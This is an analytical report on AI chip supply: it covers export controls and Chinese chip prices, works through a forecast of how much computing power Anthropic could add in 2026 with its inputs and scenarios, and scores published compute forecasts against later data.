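Prices inside China are the best evidence that the controls limit what its companies can use. CNA's source said sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, for a Blackwell server in late October 2026. If the server holds eight chips, as the H200 servers do, each costs about $375,000, roughly eight times what SemiAnalysis estimated for a Blackwell in a full rack outside China. One person's account of asking prices is weak evidence, but even half that premium would mean buyers found these chips very hard to get.

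The H200's price is harder to interpret because US policy alone cannot explain the shortage in China. A server priced at more than 6 million yuan works out to about $112,000 per chip, also far above the price elsewhere. Beijing was blocking imports that Washington had approved, and rents for the H200 were rising worldwide. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, as saying that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

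Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese chips cannot fill the gap soon. McGuire made that case in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* when the US approved the H200 in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites unreliable software for Chinese chips and limits on chipmaking equipment as obstacles. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller expects the rule on rentals to tighten the constraint further.

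Critics of the controls can point to how well Chinese firms have adapted. Morgan Stanley data, as summarised by Chip Briefing, show foreign chips falling from 90% of China's AI chips in 2021 to under 60% in 2025, and the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a strong model entirely on Chinese hardware. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes Chinese developers responding to scarcity by innovating. Better methods let developers do more with each chip but don't increase the number of chips, so the controls can limit China's chip supply even as they become less effective at holding back its AI.

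The main open question is how export controls will affect Chinese chip production in the long run. They protect Huawei's home market, giving it customers it might have lost to Nvidia and the money to improve. This effect looks too small to replace American chips within two years, since IFP still expected about 65% of China's computing power to come from US-designed chips in 2027. Over ten years, though, it might leave China with more chips of its own than it would have had without the controls.

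The controls have had much less effect on the world's total. While Nvidia can sell everything it makes, chips it may not sell to China go to other buyers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027, but Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the company's order backlog would absorb the loss. She had an interest in reassuring investors, though the shortages of 2026 make her claim plausible. If demand weakened, the loss Jefferies forecast would become more likely, and the world would end up with fewer chips.

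Designing weaker chips for China somewhat reduced the world's computing power. The H20 uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. If Nvidia had used the silicon in the 1.5 million H20s it sold to make H100s, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been up to 1.3 million H100e larger, or about 6%. The true loss is smaller because some of those pieces may have been too defective for H100s, and because the H20's memory makes it nearly as useful as an H100 for some inference work.

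## Combining the steps into one forecast

This example combines the steps to forecast how much computing power Anthropic could add to serve its customers between 31 December 2025 and two later dates, 31 March 2026 and 31 December 2026. The assumptions are that Anthropic may pay up to twice the going rent and that no government intervenes. Anthropic suits the exercise because it rents almost all of its chips, so its growth depends on what other companies will supply. The forecast excludes the roughly 1.2 million H100e that Anthropic already had.

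### The formula

Extra capacity can come from chips that already run for someone else (A) or from chips that have yet to start up (B):

added capacity = A + B

A = sum over chip generations and classes of owner of (delivered stock × share surviving × share running × share idle or released × share one buyer wins × fitness for the work)

B = the smaller of (chips ready to start, chips that new power can run) × the developer's share of them

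Other buyers can bid for the same idle chips, so A includes the share that one buyer wins. Without that share, the formula would assign all the idle chips to Anthropic. Power supply limits only B, because chips that are already running have power.

### Chips that already run for someone else

A full version of A would need a figure for every combination of chip and owner, such as Hoppers in university clusters. Nobody publishes that breakdown, so the example uses one average fitness, calculated from the mix of chips, for the large fleets. The table combines Epoch AI's quarterly sales data with its estimate that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and assumes a one-quarter deployment lag. The fitness column is a judgement about how well each chip would serve Anthropic's customers.

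| Chip family | Delivered by end of 2025 (million H100e) | Running (million H100e) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 8.0 | 5.7 | 100% |
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.3 | 4.3 | 80% |
| Google TPU | 3.7 | 2.8 | 80% |
| AMD | 1.2 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.1 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20% |
| Huawei chips and Nvidia's models for China | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0% |

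The average fitness of chips outside China is about 85%. Some of these chips are in clusters that are too small or in the wrong region. If that rules out a fifth of them, the figure falls to about 70%. By the end of 2026 Anthropic would have had time to adapt its software and accept more sites, so the 12-month forecast uses 80%.

These figures apply to serving customers. Developers stop training their leading models on a chip after about four years. The H100 came out in 2022, so Hopper chips would become less suitable for that training during the forecast year.

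The running stock is 20 million × 98% surviving × 80% running, or 15.7 million H100e. After subtracting Anthropic's own 1.2 million, the next table divides the rest by who controls the chips.

| Who controls the chips | Running (million H100e) | Idle or released, 90 days / 12 months | Won by Anthropic | Fitness, 90 days / 12 months | Added (million H100e), 90 days / 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
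| Large shared fleets | 7.1 | 12% / 20% | 20% | 70% / 80% | 0.12 / 0.23 |
| Other leading developers | 4.9 | 1% / 3% | 50% | 80% / 90% | 0.02 / 0.07 |
| Enterprises, universities and public laboratories | 1.6 | 25% / 25% | 5% | 30% / 30% | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Chinese companies | 0.9 | – | – | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 14.5 | | | | 0.15 / 0.30 |

For the large fleets, the 12% is the central estimate of idle capacity (10%) plus the chips whose leases end within a quarter, assuming three-year leases. Over a year, about 10% of the chips come off lease. Enterprises leave the largest share of their chips idle, but they add almost nothing to the total because those chips are scattered across many small clusters.

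Other leading developers keep their idle chips for their own use, so the 1% and 3% figures for them cover only the chance that one of them leases out a whole site. These figures average over two outcomes, in which a rival releases either nothing or several hundred thousand H100e at once. A single site the size of Colossus 1 would raise the 90-day forecast by more than half.

### Chips that start up during the forecast

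Makers delivered most of the chips that start up in early 2026 in late 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, they delivered about 4 million H100e in the fourth quarter. If the lag between delivery and start-up stays constant, its length hardly matters here. With a two-quarter lag, the chips starting up would be those delivered between July and September, also about 4 million H100e.

A change in the lag matters much more. If the lag lengthened by a month during the quarter, about a third of the 4 million would start late. The forecast therefore uses a range of 2.8 to 5.5 million.

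The 12-month figure depends on new deliveries. Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year and that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these imply 2.2 times as much new computing power in 2026 as in 2025. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Chipmakers delivered about 13 million H100e in 2025, so they would deliver about 29 million in 2026.
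- The delivered stock would reach 49 million at the end of 2026 and about 39 million at the end of September.
- With a one-quarter lag, the 39 million would be running by the end of December, compared with 16 million a year earlier.
- About 23 million H100e would therefore be ready to start during the year.

Slower deliveries and a two-quarter lag would give about 17 million. If deliveries grew 2.7-fold, as they did in 2025, and the lag were half a quarter, the forecast would be 31 million.

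Power is harder to estimate. The 11 million H100e that started up in 2025 needed roughly 11 gigawatts of IT power, at about a kilowatt each for that year's mix of chips. Sightline Climate counted nearly 6 gigawatts of large sites opening that year, a little over half of what the chips needed, so many of them must have gone into smaller sites or older buildings. If the same ratio held in 2026, Sightline's forecast of 8–11 gigawatts would mean about 18 gigawatts for AI chips. At 0.83 kilowatts per H100e, that is enough for about 22 million. Because the ratio comes from a single year, this forecast uses a wide range of 14 to 34 million. Sightline published its forecast in February 2026, a few weeks after the date of this one.

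The last input is Anthropic's share of the new capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet grew from 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. That gain was about 9% of all the chips that started up in 2025, with a range of 6–14% because the size of the fleet in December 2025 is uncertain.

Doubling the rent Anthropic offers would not raise its share much by March, because owners had already promised most of that capacity to customers. Anthropic would have time to sign new leases within a year, so the 12-month forecast is 11%, with a range of 7–18%. OpenAI's share was about 12% in 2025.

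### The inputs and the first answer

| Input | 90 days: low / central / high | 12 months: low / central / high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered stock, 31 December 2025 | 18 / 20 / 22 million | Same | Measured, from sales |
| Share surviving | 97% / 98% / 99% | Same | Partly measured |
| Share running | 60% / 80% / 90% | Same | Partly measured, from a few disclosed lags |
| Share idle or released, large shared fleets | 3% / 12% / 36% | 4% / 20% / 45% | Partly measured, mostly at one company |
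| Share one buyer wins, large shared fleets | 10% / 20% / 40% | Same | Judgement |
| Fitness, large shared fleets | 50% / 70% / 90% | 60% / 80% / 95% | Judgement |
| Chips ready to start | 2.8 / 4 / 5.5 million | 17 / 23 / 31 million | Measured for 90 days, projected for 12 months |
| Chips that new power can run | Included in the row above | 14 / 22 / 34 million | Judgement |
| Developer's share of chips starting up | 6% / 9% / 14% | 7% / 11% / 18% | Measured for 2025, judgement for 2026 |

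The high values for the idle or released share are lower than the sum of the highest idle share and the highest lease turnover, because the two are unlikely to be that high at the same time.

The central values give these answers:

- 90 days: 0.15 million + 4 million × 9% = 0.51 million H100e.
- 12 months: 0.30 million + 22 million × 11% = 2.7 million H100e.

Anthropic's fleet would grow to about 1.7 million H100e by the end of March and 3.9 million by the end of the year. Even in the 90-day forecast, about 70% of the gain comes from chips that nobody has used before.

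The added chips would cost $31–38 billion a year at the long-contract rents of August 2025, and twice that at the price ceiling. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $9 billion. The forecast covers what owners could supply at that price, but not whether Anthropic could pay it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth.

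A forecast about serving customers also needs to adjust the H100e count for differences in inference performance between chips. On Li's inference index, a million H100e of GB300s could serve about three times as many agentic requests as a million H100e of H200s.

### Simulating the forecast

The central answer does not show how wrong it could be. Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high values, would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme all at once. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a better range:

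1. Choose a distribution for each input, so that the true value has a 90% chance of lying between the low and high values. A log-normal distribution, in which doubling is about as likely as halving, suits most of them.
2. Draw one random value for every input.
3. Put the values through the formula and record the answer.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the answers. The middle one is the median, and the values at the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the 90% range.

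Epoch AI uses 10,000 draws in its model of chip components. Some inputs work better as yes-or-no events. For its estimate of SpaceXAI's fleet, Epoch AI gave a one-in-three chance that any of the second group of chips at Colossus 2 was running by the end of 2025, and drew a size for that group only when the answer was yes. A rival leasing out a whole site is also a yes-or-no event. If the chance of such a lease is well under 5%, it will hardly affect the 90% range, however large the site.

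Simulation also handles the two limits on new chips correctly. The central estimates are 23 million H100e for chip supply and 22 million for power, but taking the smaller limit in each draw gives a median of about 20 million. This is lower because chips run short in some draws and power in others, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

### Inputs that move together

The steps above treat every input as independent. If the inputs are linked, the range will be too narrow. In Epoch AI's sales data, for example, six estimates, one for each Blackwell model in each quarter, add up to 5.7 million H100e delivered by September 2025. If their errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the 90% range for the total would be about 5.3–6.1 million. But all six estimates depend on similar assumptions about price. If the errors all went the same way, the range would be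 4.9–6.7 million, more than twice as wide.

In the Anthropic forecast, a power shortage would link several inputs. New sites would open late and chips would wait longer to start. Tenants would hold on to their leases, so less capacity would come free, and more rivals would bid for it. All of these reduce what Anthropic can add. In a simulation, each input can share part of its randomness with the others:

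input's draw = √r × shared draw + √(1 − r) × input's own draw

The program draws standard normal values and converts them to each input's distribution, and r is the correlation between any two inputs. Epoch AI used a correlation of 0.5 between the two shares that determine how much of Google's computing power goes to DeepMind. The table uses 0.5 for four inputs: the number of chips starting up, Anthropic's share of them, the idle or released share, and the share one buyer wins.

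| Added capacity, million H100e | Central values multiplied | Independent inputs: median (90% range) | Linked inputs: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.51 | 0.53 (0.3–1.0) | 0.5 (0.25–1.3) |
| 12 months | 2.7 | 2.6 (1.5–4.3) | 2.6 (1.2–5.5) |

These figures are accurate to only about one significant figure because they come from a coarse version of the simulation, which combines ten equally likely values of each part of the formula instead of thousands of random draws. Ignoring the links makes both ranges about a third too narrow but barely changes the medians.

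For two inputs multiplied together, the effect has a simple formula:

variance of the log of the product = s₁² + s₂² + 2r × s₁ × s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the inputs' logarithms, 0.20 for the number of chips starting up in 2026 and 0.29 for Anthropic's share. If r is 0, the combined standard deviation is 0.35, and the 90% range runs from the median divided by 1.8 to the median times 1.8. If r is 0.5, that factor rises to 2.0.

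Links between estimates can also narrow a range. Epoch AI sampled its estimates of Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs independently, but noted that their errors might offset each other, since a company that buys more of one may buy less of the other. Similarly, Anthropic's share of new chips could rise as the total fell, if a power shortage mostly hit small cloud companies and left the large ones that supply Anthropic with a bigger part of what did open. The 0.5 is therefore a judgement like the others, and a careful forecaster would also try zero and 0.8.

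### Which inputs matter most

The next table ranks the inputs by how much the 12-month forecast changes when each one moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Change in 90-day answer (million H100e) | Change in 12-month answer (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of chips starting up | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| Chips that new power can run | – | 1.0 |
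| Chips ready to start | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Share idle or released, large shared fleets | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Share one buyer wins | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Share running at the end of 2025 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Fitness | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Delivered stock | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Share surviving | Under 0.01 | 0.01 |

Over a year, Anthropic's share of new chips matters more than the next three inputs combined, so a forecaster with another week for research should spend it on announced leases and the sites behind them. For the 90-day forecast, researching the assigned share at one or two hyperscalers is about as useful. Better survival curves would not help with this question.

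Power and chip supply both limit how many new chips can be used, so changing one input at a time understates their combined effect. Raising the available power from enough for 22 million H100e to enough for 34 million adds only 0.1 million H100e to the 12-month forecast, because chip supply then becomes the limit. Raising chip supply from 23 to 31 million H100e adds nothing, because there is no power for the extra chips. Raising both adds 1.0 million H100e.

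The delivered stock ranks near the bottom partly because the table varies only the stock at the end of 2025, and the number of chips ready to start covers later deliveries. It also ranks low because the question is about one buyer. The delivered stock would be one of the most important inputs to a forecast of the world's running capacity.

### A government order that overrides contracts

Suppose instead that the US government ordered companies to give Anthropic as much computing power as possible. The government would override leases and compensate the tenants who lost them, but it could not make unsuitable chips suitable. The formula stays the same, except that two new shares replace the idle and winning shares: the share of chips that are in the US, and the share whose current work the government is willing to stop.

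According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That puts about 11.3 million of the 15.7 million running H100e there, or 10.1 million without Anthropic's own. Owners also need about 5% of their chips in reserve for failures. The calculation for 90 days is:

- Running chips: 10.1 million × 70% fitness × 95% = 6.7 million.
- Chips starting up by March: 4 million × 72% × 95% = 2.7 million.
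- Total within technical limits: about 9.5 million.

No government would take all of this computing power, because hospitals, banks and other AI developers use the same chips. If a government stopped half of the other work, Anthropic would gain about 4.7 million H100e, nine times what it could rent. Stopping 20–90% of that work would give 1.9–8.5 million. The share depends on the emergency, and data about chips cannot narrow the range.

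Over 12 months, the same assumptions give about 11 million H100e, four times the commercial estimate. The gap is smaller than at 90 days because the market has time to deliver new chips within a year, whereas almost everything useful is under contract in the first 90 days.

The order would help a single large training run much less, because slow links between sites limit a run to roughly the size of the largest site. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months and stood at 300,000 H100e in June 2025, which implies about 540,000 by December. Anthropic was already the main user of about 470,000 H100e at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Taking over the rest of the country's chips would let it serve many more users or run many more experiments, but would barely increase the size of its largest run.

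### A halt to new chip deliveries

In the other variant, chipmakers deliver nothing after 31 December 2025. The 90-day answer stays at about 0.5 million H100e, because the chips due to start up by March have already left the factories. The 12-month answer falls by about three-quarters, because only about 4 million H100e would start up during the year instead of 22 million. Anthropic would get 0.44 million if its share stayed at 11%, plus up to 0.3 million from chips already running. Other tenants would probably refuse to give up leases in such a shortage, which would reduce the total from about 0.7 million to 0.6 million.

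Power would no longer be a limit, because developers would finish buildings that had no chips to fill them. Most growth would have to come from chips that other users were running. To triple its fleet during 2026, Anthropic would need another 2.4 million H100e, including about 1.9 million from other users, or 13% of the computing power they were running.

A disaster at the factories would take longer to have this effect. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. If TSMC had started no new wafers after 31 December, the chips already in production would have kept arriving for another five to eight months. About 15 to 20 million H100e would still have come online in 2026, and the 12-month forecast would have fallen by only 10–30%. The full loss would have come in 2027.

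### The forecast with the newest stock figure

The same formula works from 30 June 2026, when about 32 million H100e had been delivered and about 25 million were running, but two inputs need to change. On-demand machines had sold out by then, so the idle or released share of the large fleets takes its low value, 3% for 90 days and 4% for 12 months. Power is also tighter. If deliveries kept growing at the recent pace, about 39 million H100e would be ready to start by mid-2027, and they would need about 32 gigawatts of IT power. If data-centre openings provided 27 gigawatts, 50% more than the estimate for 2026, that could run about 33 million H100e.

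| Added capacity, million H100e | From 31 December 2025 | From 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.51 | 0.7 |
| 12 months | 2.7 | 3.8 |

The stock grew by 60% in those six months, but both forecasts grew by only about 40%. The idle pool was nearly empty in the 90-day forecast, and power had replaced chips as the clear limit in the 12-month one. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Epoch AI's model gives each of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips about 2.2 times a GB300's capacity for agentic inference. Rubin would therefore ease the power limit on serving customers only if it used less than 2.2 times as much electricity as a GB300.

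## Testing forecasts against what happened

Other forecasters have also estimated how much of the total stock of chips somebody can use, and some of their figures are now old enough to check. One forecast from April 2025 predicted the world's stock at the end of that year to within about 10%. Forecasters' estimates of the usable share have a weaker record, and most rest on little evidence.

### How published models get from stock to usable supply

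*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, divides an estimate of the world's total computing power by ten to allow for the part that nobody could reallocate. The result is the starting supply for an imaginary planner, who decides how much the world invests in chips, research and other capital, and how to split computing power between training and inference.

Such a round factor looks more like a rough allowance than a measurement, and whether it is a good one depends on the user. In the worked example for Anthropic, commercial bidding would add 2.5% of the delivered stock in 90 days, and a government order that stopped half of other users' work would add 24%. A tenth lies between these and is close to the share of the running stock that OpenAI, the largest single user among the leading developers, had at the end of 2025.

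If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold cut in it delays the predicted outcome by two and a half years. The delay could be shorter in GATE because the planner can invest in new chips, but the model makes rapid expansion expensive.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the computing power behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research by the end of 2027. It divides the world's stock of computing power among its owners, then among the companies that use it, and finally splits the leading developer's share by type of work. The evidence gets weaker at each step. The split among owners rests on analysts' figures for 2024 server spending and companies' announced budgets for 2025. For the split among companies using the chips, Dean inferred the size of OpenAI's fleet from its reported costs, but placed Anthropic slightly behind mainly because it had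 less revenue and fewer users. Dean calls the split by type of work a "best guess".

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning (2025), forecasts how many models will exceed the training-compute thresholds that governments use in regulation. Its median is 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. Kumar and Manning project the computing power used for all AI work, assign part of it to training models for release, and divide that part among models of different sizes.

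Two of their main inputs come from an earlier analysis by Dean, so those inputs do not independently support *AI 2027*. The first is their assumption that 40% of computing power goes to training in 2025 and 2026. But in Dean's forecast, the 40% applies only to the leading developer's own computing power. If all five leading developers used 40% of their chips for training runs, that would be only about 15% of the chips running worldwide, and everyone else would have to do a great deal of training to bring the total to 40%.

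Kumar and Manning average Dean's growth rate of 3.4-fold a year with a historical rate of 6.3 to get 4.1. Dean's 3.4 is the product of 2.25-fold growth in the world's stock and 1.5-fold growth in the leading company's share of it, but Kumar and Manning treat the 1.5 as growth in the share of the stock doing AI work. With 2.25 in place of 3.4, their average would be about 3.3, and the difference compounds to a factor of two and a half over four years.

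The forecasters have better evidence for how much of all training compute goes to the year's largest model. In their data, GPT-3 used 46% in 2020 and Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. They let the share vary from 5% to 50%, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the share remains given the past data. They also applied the model to 2020 to 2023, but they had already fitted it to data from those years, so a good match would be weak evidence that it can forecast.

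| Forecast | Share | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | World's computing power open to the planner | 10% | Rough allowance |
| Dean | Leading developer's part of the world's stock | 5% in 2024, 20% by end of 2027 | Reported costs, then projection |
| Dean | Leading developer's chips used for training runs | 40%, falling to 20% by late 2027 | Guess |
| Kumar and Manning | AI computing power used to train released models | 40%, then 30% from 2027 | Dean's earlier analysis |
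| Kumar and Manning | Largest model's part of training compute | 5–50% | Past models |

### The AI 2027 stock forecast

Dean put the stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and expected it to grow 2.25-fold a year. The table compares the stock this implies with Epoch AI's counts. The end-2023 count is the sum of the quarterly rows in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The last row is a projection that assumes quarterly deliveries keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

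| Date | Dean (million H100e) | Epoch AI's data (million H100e) | Dean's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 times too high |
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 7 | 21% too high |
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 10% too low |
| Mid-2026 | 27 (interpolated) | 32 | 16% too low |
| End of 2026 | 40 | about 51 | about 22% too low |

The close result for 2025 is partly due to two errors that offset each other. Dean's starting estimate was too high, partly because Dean overestimated early sales of chips other than Nvidia's. For 2023, Dean's estimate of 1.2 million H100e for Nvidia is close to Epoch AI's 1.1 million, but Dean added 0.8 million for other makers, mostly Google, while Epoch AI's data show about 0.2 million for Google. Those data leave out some early chips, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

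Dean then underestimated growth. Dean treated packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks, guessed that capacity for both would double each year, and cut that rate to 1.65-fold because newer chips are harder to make. Dean also expected chip efficiency to improve 1.35-fold a year, which implied total growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Deliveries have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If Dean was right about efficiency, production grew about 1.85-fold a year, so the cut was too large.

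The mid-2026 figure of 32 million comes from applying a growth rate to an older count, so it needs a check. ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’* gives Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to July 2026 as $89 billion. Assume that a sixth of this was networking equipment and that the average chip cost $43,000 and equalled 2.5 H100e:

- $89 billion × 5/6 = about $74 billion for chips and servers.
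- $74 billion ÷ $43,000 = 1.7 million chips, or 4.3 million H100e.

Dean's path allows for about 5 million H100e from all makers in the second quarter. Nvidia seems to have sold 4.3 million over roughly the same months, and Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1 million more from Google's TPUs. AMD, Amazon and Huawei would add to that. The higher count is therefore more plausible, even though the assumed price dates from 2025.

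Dean's power figures were also too low. Dean expected 40 million H100e to need 29 gigawatts at the end of 2026, including cooling. New chips need 0.83 kilowatts per H100e, so 40 million H100e would draw 33 gigawatts before cooling, and older chips need more. A forecaster who used both Dean's stock and power figures would overestimate how many chips could start.

### The AI 2027 shares

Dean's estimate for the leading developer has held up well so far. Dean forecast that it would have 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million, around the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI at 1.74 million. Dean put the company's 2025 computing costs at $16 billion, and OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion. For 2026, Dean expected $40 billion, while OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion.

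The estimate for Anthropic was much worse. Dean estimated that it had 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI later put the figure at 209,000 based on the company's cloud spending, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000. Dean had relied partly on revenue, which was a poor guide to the size of a fleet, and partly on a reported cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips, some of which may not yet have been running.

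The forecasts of how developers would use their computing power had mixed accuracy. Dean expected the leading developer to use 30% of its 2025 computing power to serve outside customers, but reported figures suggest that OpenAI used about half. Anthropic's figures are closer to Dean's forecast of 28% for 2026. Its prospectus shows that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of that year. For 2024, Dean put training runs at 40% of the total and research experiments at 4%, whereas Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing that year went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

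Using one developer's split to estimate another's can therefore be off by a factor of two. In a fleet of 1.7 million H100e, the difference between 27% and 50% is about 0.4 million H100e.

### What Epoch AI expected in May 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the world's computing power to grow about as fast in 2026 as in 2025, when it tripled, though a footnote gave a range of two- to threefold. Tripling would bring the stock to 60 million H100e. The data now point to about 51 million, which is within the footnote's range, but the headline figure looks too high. Dean's figure of 40 million was too low by about as much.

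Epoch AI reached its figure by assuming that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would keep growing by about 70% a year, but it grew much faster. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that the five hyperscalers spent $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. With the usual 30% annual improvement in computing power per dollar, that would buy 2.8 times as much computing power. Deliveries have been growing only about 2.5-fold, so even a forecaster who knew the 2026 spending exactly would have overestimated them. Rising memory prices probably absorbed part of the extra money, and some of it paid for buildings and for chips that will arrive later.

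The third-party forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 are harder to check, because neither company has published a total. Anthropic reportedly plans for more than 3.5 gigawatts, so it would have to beat that plan by a wide margin to reach the forecast.

For OpenAI, the spending plan allows a rough test:

- OpenAI went from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, an average of about 1.1 if growth was steady, and spent $16.3 billion. That is $14.5 billion per gigawatt for a year.
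- At that price, $50 billion would pay for an average of 3.5 gigawatts through 2026.
- Steady growth from 1.9 gigawatts with that average ends the year at about 5.7.

If OpenAI paid 20% more per gigawatt than in 2025, it would end the year with only about 4 gigawatts. The forecast for OpenAI is therefore achievable, but it depends on the company spending what it planned at close to 2025 prices.

### The worked forecast for Anthropic

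The forecast for Anthropic, dated 31 December 2025, was 0.51 million added H100e by the end of March 2026 and 2.7 million by the end of December. Checking it is a weaker test than scoring Dean, because its inputs include judgements made late in 2026, when much of the outcome was public.

Anthropic's computing bill allows a rough check of the forecast for March. Epoch AI's figures imply that the company was spending about $11.5 billion a year at the end of 2025. Its bill for the first quarter of 2026 was about $3.35 billion, an annual rate 17% higher. If spending rose steadily and the price per chip did not change, the fleet grew by about a third in the quarter, or 0.4 million H100e, so the forecast was slightly high.

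Two methods give a provisional figure for December. The first uses power capacity, where going from 1.4 to 3.5 gigawatts would add 2.1 to 2.5 million H100e, depending on the mix of chips. The second adds up known deals. Anthropic will have about 0.9 million H100e from SpaceX at full delivery if it pays the same price per H100e as Google does. Amazon aimed to bring a gigawatt of Trainium online for Anthropic in 2026, which would be about 0.75 million H100e at Trainium2's efficiency. Those two deals alone come to about 1.7 million.

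TPUs would add to that sum. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai reported that Anthropic overtook Google as Broadcom's largest customer for custom chips in the May to July period. All of these are plans or prices, so the year-end figure could still be lower.

| Input, 12-month forecast | Forecast | Best estimate in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gained from other leading developers' running chips | 0.07 million H100e | About 0.3 million |
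| Chips starting up worldwide | 22 million H100e | About 24 million, if power allowed |
| Anthropic's share of them | 11% | 7–9% |
| Total added | 2.7 million H100e | 2.1–2.5 million |

The forecast was furthest off, in proportion, on the capacity that rivals would release. Colossus 1 alone gave Anthropic about four times the forecast amount, because the forecast had averaged in only a small chance of a whole site changing hands. A higher probability would have helped, since the site's owner was already moving its own training elsewhere. The error in Anthropic's share of new chips was smaller in proportion but larger in absolute terms, at about half a million H100e. The two errors partly cancelled, so the total was more accurate than the reasoning behind it justified.

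OpenAI's planned spending implies that it took between 11% and 19% of the new chips, compared with 12% in 2025. A forecaster who assumed each company would keep its 2025 share would have somewhat overestimated Anthropic's share and might have underestimated OpenAI's by a wide margin.

### Keeping a forecast honest

Forecasters should define their terms in writing before the outcome is known. "Five gigawatts" can mean IT power or the power of the whole facility, and it can include contracted capacity that has no electricity yet. The forecast by Satariano and colleagues of 200 million "chips" by the end of 2028 is also ambiguous, because it could mean physical chips or H100 equivalents, and 80 million Blackwells would be enough to make 200 million H100 equivalents.

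A usable entry might give a median forecast of 51 million H100e delivered worldwide by 31 December 2026, with a 90% range of 42 to 60 million, measured by Epoch AI's sales count as it stands on 30 June 2027. The range is a judgement, but anyone could score it against that count.

Fixing the date of the count matters because the counts change. Epoch AI's first release of its sales data, in January 2026, gave a total of more than 15 million H100e. Dean's figure of 18 million for the end of 2025 would have looked up to 20% too high against that total, but it was 10% too low against the later figure of 20 million.

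Such revisions are routine. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded that its estimates of chip ownership had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. A forecaster should keep every version of the forecast with its date, its data and the reason for the change, and score the first version as well as the last, because scoring only the last would hide the errors in earlier versions.

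Errors in the stock and errors in the mobilised share need separate scores, because they call for different repairs:

outcome ÷ forecast = (actual stock ÷ forecast stock) × (actual share ÷ forecast share)

For Dean's leading developer at the end of 2025, this gives 1.08 = 1.11 × 0.97. The forecast stock was too low and the forecast share was almost exactly right. For Anthropic a year earlier, it gives 0.58 = 0.82 × 0.71, so the error in the share was larger. A small error in a share may not be meaningful, though, because Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI, 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, is far wider than Dean's error.

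Between scoring dates, three early signs can show that an input needs revising. The thresholds in the table are rough judgements.

| Sign | Input it bears on | When to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Rents on leases of up to a year | Idle or released share | A change of 20% within a quarter |
| Chipmakers' stocks of finished chips, in days of sales | Growth of deliveries | A rise in two successive quarters |
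| Powered megawatts at tracked sites | Chips that new power can run | 15% above or below the forecast path |

Each sign can mislead on its own. Chipmakers build up inventory before launching a new generation and buy parts early when they fear a shortage, so their stock of finished chips is a better measure than their total inventory. Neither measure includes racks that customers have bought and stored, as Amazon has. Epoch AI keeps adding sites to its database, so the forecaster should compare the same sites each time.

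Looking at rents, inventories and powered megawatts together helps to separate causes. If rents and inventories both rise, chips are probably waiting for power. If rents fall while inventories rise, demand has probably weakened. If rents fall while powered megawatts grow quickly and inventories stay flat, new supply is the more likely cause. That last pattern would support SemiAnalysis's explanation of the fall in rents in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive said in August that the company could not make enough chips to meet demand, but its accounts for the following quarters will be better evidence.
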